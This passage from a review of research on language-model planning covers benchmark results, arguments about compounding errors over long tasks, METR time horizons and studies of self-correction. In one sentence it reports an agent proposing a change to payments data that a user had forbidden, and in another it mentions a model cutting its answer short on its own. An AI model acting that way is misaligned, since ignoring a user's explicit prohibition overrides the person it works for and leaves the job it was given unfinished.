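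The marking was also strict. A list with one action missing scored zero, and partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview misidentified the first failing step of a plan, it was off by exactly one step 86% of the time, so about 90% of its answers were within one step of the correct one. This standard makes sense for Kokel and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models could serve as components of a classical planner, because such a planner can't use an answer that is nearly right. But a model can find a valid plan without listing every action available at each step.

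The low scores on what can never happen are harder to dismiss, because they match o1-preview's failure to spot impossible problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put the same questions to newer open models with up to 27 billion weights. They compared several statistical models of the scores, and the one they preferred has two separate skills, which multiply:

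$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, each $\theta$ is a language model's level in one skill, each $b$ is how much of that skill the question requires, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a probability. The first skill is following single actions and their effects, and the second is working out what can and can't be reached. Because the two probabilities multiply, a strength in one skill can't make up for a weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance on the first part of a question and 30% on the second, it answers correctly 27% of the time, and raising the 90% to 99% only raises this to about 30%.

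Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first skill but hardly affected the second. Huang and colleagues also had the models keep files of visited states and dead ends, as a search program does. This gave no advantage over ordinary reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use the set-up. The models they tested are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best systems may not have this weakness. Corrêa's tasks can't settle this because they only require models to produce plans, never to judge that no plan exists.

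### GPT-5 and the sliding tiles

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested four models without tools on 50 solvable positions of a much simpler puzzle, the 8-puzzle. The 8-puzzle is a 3×3 tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so a search program solves it almost instantly. GPT-5-Thinking did best, but it solved only 15 of the 50, even with a prompt that described a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one.

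Feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking considerably. Schepanowski and Ling gave it three more attempts from the point where it went wrong, and told it what the mistake was and how long the shortest solution was. It then solved 34 of the 50. Its solutions took 24 minutes and 49 moves on average, though 21 moves would have been enough.

Their most striking result came from asking for one move at a time. The model saw the current board, the legal moves and its own last move, then chose the next one. No model solved a single puzzle this way, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. The test was harsh because the model had to start afresh at each move without a record of the positions it had visited, so a wasteful plan could easily undo the progress made by the previous move. But GPT-5-Thinking evidently wasn't finding short solutions, because a model that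 found the shortest one each time would have moved one step closer with every move and still reached the goal.

GPT-5 had no tools either when it solved 205 of Corrêa's tasks, so neither model age nor a lack of tools explains the difference in results. The puzzle itself is a more likely reason. Putting one tile in place often means moving others that were already right, so the goals can't be dealt with one by one as they can in Spanner. GPT-5's weak score in Sokoban fits this explanation. But 50 positions of a single puzzle are a small sample, as Schepanowski and Ling acknowledge.

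With tools, GPT-5 could write a short search program and run it. Schepanowski and Ling did not allow this because they wanted to test the model alone.

### The same model at 100% and 6%

Tests published in 2026 used newer models, and the results vary widely. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, another standard domain, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 within its five-minute limit. The team had picked problems that are hard for classical planners, so the comparison favored GPT-5.2, but its perfect score is still impressive.

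In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 6.2% on the 600 Mystery problems from PlanBench, and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 scored 60.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.2 on these small puzzles in 2024, so it seems more likely that GPT-5.2 did little reasoning before it answered than that it is really so much worse at them. Planning scores are hard to interpret without knowing how long the model could reason.

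Everyday constraints remain difficult for models even with plenty of reasoning. *PlanningBench* (2026) checks each plan against a list of requirements. GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, met 92% of the individual requirements but satisfied the whole list in only 63% of cases. Small error rates add up. If a wedding plan has six independent requirements, each with a 92% chance of being met, it will meet all six only about 61% of the time.

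Planning from images is much harder still. In *Planning with the Views* (2026), models had to work out, over several turns, a series of moves that would lead to a given view. They could follow the effect of individual moves fairly well, but the best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in only 21.3% of cases. This supports LeCun's view that skill with written rules doesn't carry over easily to the visual world, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent. GPT-5.4 Pro, which probably uses more computation on each answer, did better than the ordinary GPT-5.4.

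### A rhyme chosen in advance

All these tests judge a model by the plans it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning inside the network by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet without writing out any reasoning. The first line mentioned a carrot and ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the internal patterns that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The second line ended in "rabbit".

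The word "carrot" might have activated the model's "rabbit" pattern without affecting what it wrote next, so the researchers tested this by changing the patterns. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

This is planning in a modest sense, because the model selected the end of the line first, then earlier words that led to it. It is also a counterexample to the idea that training on the next token can't teach a model to look ahead. A couplet is a tiny, easy version of the stories that Bachmann and Nagarajan had worried about. The plan covers a single line, many sentences would do, and a poor choice of word seldom makes the ending impossible. In a delivery problem, by contrast, a truck that leaves without its parcel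 can't deliver it. Anthropic was also studying its own model, with a method that gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read their open models' internal activity during actual planning questions and predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments, so the models contained some useful information that their answers didn't reflect. A classifier like this can show that information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention like Anthropic's.

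## Do mistakes build up over long tasks?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about length. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that they are "doomed". One of his slides, which the trade site PPC Land quotes, gives the reason in a line of algebra. Suppose a model has a probability $e$ of making a mistake on each token. It gets the first token right with probability $1-e$, the first two with probability $(1-e)(1-e)$, and a whole answer of $n$ tokens with probability

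$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

However small $e$ is, this falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. To find the length at which the model has an even chance, set the probability to 1/2 and take logarithms:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-e)}$$

With an error rate of 1%, the answer is about 69 steps. With 0.1%, it is about 693.

The formula depends on two assumptions. The first, which is stated on the slide, is that errors are independent, so a mistake in one place doesn't change the chance of a mistake elsewhere. The second is that the model never recovers from a mistake, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

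If the formula is applied to every token with an error rate of 1%, it predicts that models would go wrong within 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words, about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with what they write. The formula is more plausible if $n$ counts the steps of a task, but even then 1% is too high for some tasks. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift puzzle Miconic, and with a 1% error rate per step, the chance of that would be about one in 35 million. The useful questions are how large $e$ is on real tasks, whether it stays constant, and how often a model recovers from a mistake.

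### What recovery changes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but proposes comparing it with a model of errors that allows recovery. At each step the system is either on track or off it. It goes off track with probability $e$ and gets back with probability $r$. Let $\pi$ be the long-run share of steps on which it is on track. That share stays constant when the system leaves the track as often as it returns:

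$$\pi e=(1-\pi)r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{r}{r+e}$$

If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, the system is on track 91% of the time, however long the task is.

| Steps | Chance of being on track, no recovery | With 10% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 69 | 50% | 91% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 91% |

A modest ability to recover therefore removes the exponential decline. But the two columns suit different tasks. An agent fixing a bug can break the program several times and still succeed if the tests pass at the end. An agent that deletes a customer's files on step 40 has failed, even if it does everything else well. Most long tasks probably involve some mistakes that can be fixed and some that can't. If one mistake in ten can't be fixed, such mistakes occur on about 0.1% of steps, and LeCun's formula applies to them. The chance of success still declines exponentially, but it takes around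 700 steps to halve.

Some recent theory still rules out recovery from mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an answer is from a reference text and assumes that later tokens never bring the two closer together, a property it calls monotonicity.

By that standard, a wrong total still counts against a model even if the model later corrects it. This makes sense for text where every word matters, but not for a reasoning model's scratch work, where only the final answer does.

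The assumption that $e$ is the same everywhere also looks doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few "key" ones, such as factual claims and logical turns, and a majority that grammar and the preceding text almost dictate. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, then

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

In one cited measurement, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would have 90 of these key tokens. If the error rate were 1% on those and almost zero on the rest, the whole text would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

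If key tokens make up a fixed 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential, only eleven times slower. To avoid exponential decline, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, for example because an argument requires a limited number of decisions however long it is. They offer this as a hypothesis and haven't fitted their formula to data. The hypothesis seems plausible for an essay that elaborates one idea, but less so for a delivery plan in which every extra parcel requires new decisions.

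### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate in a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), so it only had to carry out the steps.

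Almost all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate rose as the task went on. If it had been constant, an error rate of about 4.5% per turn would have given the same result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. As they made more of the earlier answers wrong, accuracy on turn 100 fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a string of wrong sums with another wrong sum. Models with over 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns when the earlier answers were correct, but wrong ones still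 lowered their accuracy.

This breaks LeCun's assumption of independence in the direction that hurts the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect. If $\bar q$ is the error rate with a clean history and $c$ is the influence of each earlier error, the error rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.02, the error rate reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to a real model. If self-conditioning raised $e$ from 1% to 7% while the recovery rate $r$ stayed at 10%, the share of time on track would drop from 91% to 59%.

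Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, however, because the context contains no mistakes before it. It therefore affects the chance of success only in tasks where a model could otherwise have recovered from a mistake, not in those where a single mistake is fatal.

Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and toward getting the answer right. They also started each turn without their earlier reasoning and didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context helped the ordinary models too, which suggests that developers can partly reduce the problem by limiting what a model reads.

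Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The task is easy, and a model can split a sum into parts and add them in any order, so this error rate doesn't apply to tasks where each step depends on the last. But the result shows why progress on short questions can be misleading. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step is barely visible on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

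### The Tower of Hanoi

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves.

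On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Even putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

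Much of the collapse could be simple arithmetic, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 1% error per move | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with a steady error rate of 1% would therefore seem to start failing abruptly between five and eight disks, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. This also explains why giving models the solution method didn't help. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models started correctly and followed the right plan for many moves, so they evidently already knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out.

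A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the early moves should be no harder. The kind of task evidently mattered more than its length. In the River Crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat, the model made a mistake after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of that puzzle.

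Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment instead. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and three of his objections deserve a closer look:

- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution, yet the models got a zero for failing to find one. This is a real error in the test. It doesn't affect the smaller, solvable puzzles on which the models had already failed.
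- **Length.** Listing every move takes about ten tokens per move, and in one replication a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. He infers that they chose to stop early. That may account for some of the failures, but Apple's record of where Claude's moves first went wrong suggests that it made real mistakes as well.
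- **Code.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could have learned the program from its training text.

The two papers show less about planning than their titles suggest. The models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they couldn't reliably write out hundreds of moves. The program is the better answer for a user with a computer, but the mistakes still matter for judging how reliable a model is when no program exists.

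Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that a system built on language models had solved the puzzle with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and surrounded it with a program that worked in three ways:

1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The model saw the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.
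2. The program called the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other.
3. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were a sign that the model was confused.

If the model is right with probability $p$ and has one rival answer, the answer that first leads by $k$ votes is right with probability

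$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the program accepts a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Over a million moves, that gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

Voting also needs independence, in this case between different attempts at the same move. If the model always made the same mistake in the same position, more votes would only confirm it. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 positions, and it got none of them wrong both times. Some positions were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away the long and badly formatted answers made such shared mistakes rarer. Every call also began with a short, fresh context, so the model couldn't copy its own earlier errors.

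LeCun had said the problem needed a major redesign. The run supports him insofar as it relied heavily on the program around the model. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise credits splitting the task and cross-checking each piece. But the redesign did not change the language model itself, which still produced one token at a time.

The run doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can plan, since people supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. Meyerson and colleagues did this to test execution separately, and say that finding a good division automatically is an open question. Their voting method also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. A driver choosing between Calais and Dieppe can't count on that, since ten models could all vote for Dieppe because it sounds like a sensible port, and be wrong about the ferry.

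### Wrong turns at the start

Slips in arithmetic and misplaced disks can happen anywhere in a task, but a bad choice of route does the most damage when it comes early, because every later step builds on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied such choices in agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Each network contained a valid path to the answer, so when an agent failed to find it, the cause was how the agent chose its steps.

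They compared four ways of choosing which link to follow. "Single step" takes whichever link looks best now. Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each link looked. Lookahead first explores a little way beyond each link. Their method, FLARE, simulates paths about three steps deep and has a language model compare where they end up. It uses those scores to revise the value of the first step, takes only that step, and then plans again, much as AlphaZero searches before each move.

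The researchers also built traps, links that looked attractive at once but led to poor results later.

| Method | Fell for a trap on the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

LeCun's assumption that agents can't recover from errors was nearly true for the single-step agents, since about 95% of their first errors were fatal. When the researchers forced every method to take the right first step, the differences between the methods disappeared. This is good evidence that a wrong first step caused the later failures.

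Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. They prove that an agent which always takes the best-looking next step can do arbitrarily badly, and that looking even one step ahead avoids the failure in some environments. But the proof applies to "reasoning" only because they define it as taking the best-looking step. A reasoning model can write out where several routes lead and reject the bad ones before acting. The main experiments also used Llama and GPT-4o models, which predate most of the training behind reasoning models.

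Their own results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, make the gap look smaller. An agent using FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think reached 77.4% without any explicit search. It seems to have learned much of what the search provides through training, at least on these tasks.

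In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents break down. They lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They then ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on the longer tasks, for a total of over 3,100 runs.

Success usually stayed steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Web agents broke down after only a few extensions, and robots got worse almost immediately, while agents working with operating systems and databases lasted longer. A constant error rate would produce a smoother decline. The shape of the decline is hard to interpret, though, because one extension could add several actions, such as two or three filters in a database task.

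A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 40 runs. About 73% involved problems that arose during the work, such as bad plans, misread instructions or unnoticed changes in the environment. The rest came from lost information, ignored constraints and false assumptions. In one example, an agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, so every later analysis that uses the table has the same error. In another, a user forbids any change to the payments data, and the agent later proposes one even though the instruction is still in its context.

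Voting on each step might not catch the first error, because the later steps are all correct given the faulty table. Checking the table against its purpose would catch it. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend such checks, along with better memory, and doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem. Their evidence doesn't fully support that doubt, because they didn't compare small and large versions of the same model.

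### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) compares very different tasks by how long they take skilled people. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in one hour.

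| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%. METR's first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. The January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months.

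If each model had a constant failure rate, GPT-4 would have had about an 18% chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.1%. LeCun's formula doesn't describe how fast $e$ can fall from one generation of models to the next, and so far $e$ has fallen quickly.

The longest time horizons are also the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the data, and a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change it by hours.

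Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's early results looked like LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour ones. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, and that failing any one part means failing the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

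His model makes a prediction that METR's figures can test. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, however good the agent is:

$$\frac{H_{80}}{H_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

METR's evaluations in 2025, which used an earlier version of its task set, gave these pairs:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
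| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to the prediction. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. The estimates have wide margins of error, but in all three cases the ratio is lower than the model predicts. These agents failed more often on short tasks, or less often on long ones, than they would have at a constant rate of failure.

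Recovery is one possible reason. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Each half follows Ord's model exactly, but together they give a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The agent soon fails most of the tasks it is bad at, so the long tasks it completes are mostly ones it is good at. The low ratios therefore can't show whether newer agents are better at correcting their mistakes or just more uneven across tasks.

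For anyone relying on an agent, uneven performance matters as much as the average. If the failure rate were constant, an agent would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks about 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, that is about ten minutes of human work, and the measured pairs suggest that even this may be too optimistic.

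## Can a model correct itself without outside checks?

A model can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake. This is easy when the mistake has an obvious effect, such as crashing a program. Otherwise the model has to find the mistake by rereading its own work, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from what it adds to its context.

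There is good reason to expect a model to catch mistakes by rereading its answer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A planner may have to search billions of states to find a plan, but anyone can check the finished plan by going through it line by line to see whether each action is possible.

But this argument compares a reliable solver with a reliable checker, whereas in self-correction the same weights produce the answer and check it. If a model has wrongly learned that the Dieppe ferry takes trucks, it will send the parcel through Dieppe and then approve the plan because of the same error. It is more likely to catch a slip, such as driving off before loading the parcel, because following the plan step by step would expose it.

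### Early successes that relied on the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the encouraging first reports of self-correction came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The experimenters ended the revision as soon as the model got a problem right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, by which point it had lost a net 13 right answers.

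Some other gains disappeared in a fairer comparison. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated a problem did better than one copy answering once, but the debate used nine answers. It scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, self-correction had seemed to help because the later prompts explained the task better than the first. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

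### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave GPT-4 harder problems with many possible answers. Some were Game of 24 problems, which involve combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and some were graph colouring problems, which involve colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The other problems came from Blocksworld and its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld.

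GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to judge it. If it rejected the answer, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's judgment with a program that always judged correctly. They ran 100 problems of each type:

| Problems solved | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Program replies only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
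|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. A major cause was that it rejected correct answers and replaced them with worse ones. When tested only as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Its overall accuracy on Mystery plans was 79.6%, but a checker that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%, because most of the plans were wrong.

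The experiment also helps explain the earlier LLM-Modulo results, which didn't separate the value of criticism from the value of extra tries. In three of the four puzzles, it hardly mattered whether the program named an error or only reported that there was one. Fresh attempts with no criticism did about as well in two of those puzzles and somewhat worse in the Game of 24. In all three, GPT-4 did better with 25 fresh attempts than with any form of criticism. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

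Blocksworld is an exception to this conclusion. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, too large a gain to be due to chance, and worked much better than making 15 fresh attempts. Blocksworld was also the only puzzle in which GPT-4's own criticism helped. Perhaps GPT-4 could use criticism there because it already understood the task fairly well.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a much larger benefit from self-criticism in Blocksworld. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also predates reasoning models. They gave it the preconditions and effects of every action and told it to check the actions in order, working out the new state after each one. If it found a fault, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in its context. Its score on the 600 PlanBench problems rose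 from 49.8% to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68% to 89.5%.

When the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict counted, it scored nearly as well as it did with a perfect checker. The method worked less well on a harder set of Logistics problems, where the score rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, and it didn't help the smaller model Gemma 2 27B at all in Blocksworld.

This is good evidence against the general claim that models can't find their own planning errors. The model had no outside checks during the test, but people had supplied the checking procedure. For some of the Blocksworld tests, they also gave the model examples of correct criticism, and used a plan checker to confirm the verdicts in those examples.

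### The generation-verification gap

Whether self-criticism helps depends on how well the model's verdicts separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, and $J(f[w])$ the share that are right after a checker has filtered them. Then

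$$\text{gap}=J(f[w])-J(f)$$

Suppose a model writes 100 plans for one parcel puzzle and 40 of them are valid. It then judges each plan and keeps the ones it accepts:

| What the checker does | Valid plans kept | Invalid plans kept | Valid share of the kept plans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most errors | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 64% | +24 points |
| Shares the solver's errors | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 40% | 0 |
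| Prefers the solver's errors | 24 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 33% | −7 points |

The checker in the first row is far from perfect, since it throws away eight valid plans and keeps 18 bad ones, but it still helps a great deal. The checker in the second row recognises valid plans just as often and is useless, because it accepts invalid ones at the same rate. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

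$$\text{gap}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}-p$$

This is above zero exactly when $a$ is larger than $b$. As a rough check, if GPT-4's error rates as a checker held for its own first answers, the formula implies that filtering would raise the share of valid Blocksworld plans from 40% to about 75%, but lower the share of correct colourings from 16% to 11%. The loop's actual results, 55% and 2%, moved in the same directions but were worse in both cases. One reason may be that the loop also fed GPT-4 its own mistaken criticism, whereas filtering only discards answers.

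Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or reason, by drawing 128 answers to each question. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero for every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by rechecking its answer.

On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, self-checking helped the largest Qwen2 model but gave the three smaller ones practically no gain, even though a filled-in grid is much easier to check than to find. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, got 8.8% right, and filtering added 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that models have seen many worked checks of mathematics in their training text but few of Sudoku. If so, a task that is easy to check in theory helps a model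 only once it has learned how to check it.

They also used different models as solver and checker. A stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger solver narrowed it because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Self-correction therefore won't necessarily become more useful as a model improves at both solving and checking. When they trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds.

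### When the criticism is nearly perfect

Even good criticism helps only if the model solving the problem can use it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models far better criticism than they could have produced themselves. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full worked solution if one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models, and each had up to ten rounds.

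The scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. For each test, the researchers estimated the score a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback it received. Every model fell short of that estimate, and on the AIME mathematics competition even the best models were 15% to 25% below it.

The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to the solver not incorporating clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels on a sample. One of the 100% figures is for the AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it is based on few failures.

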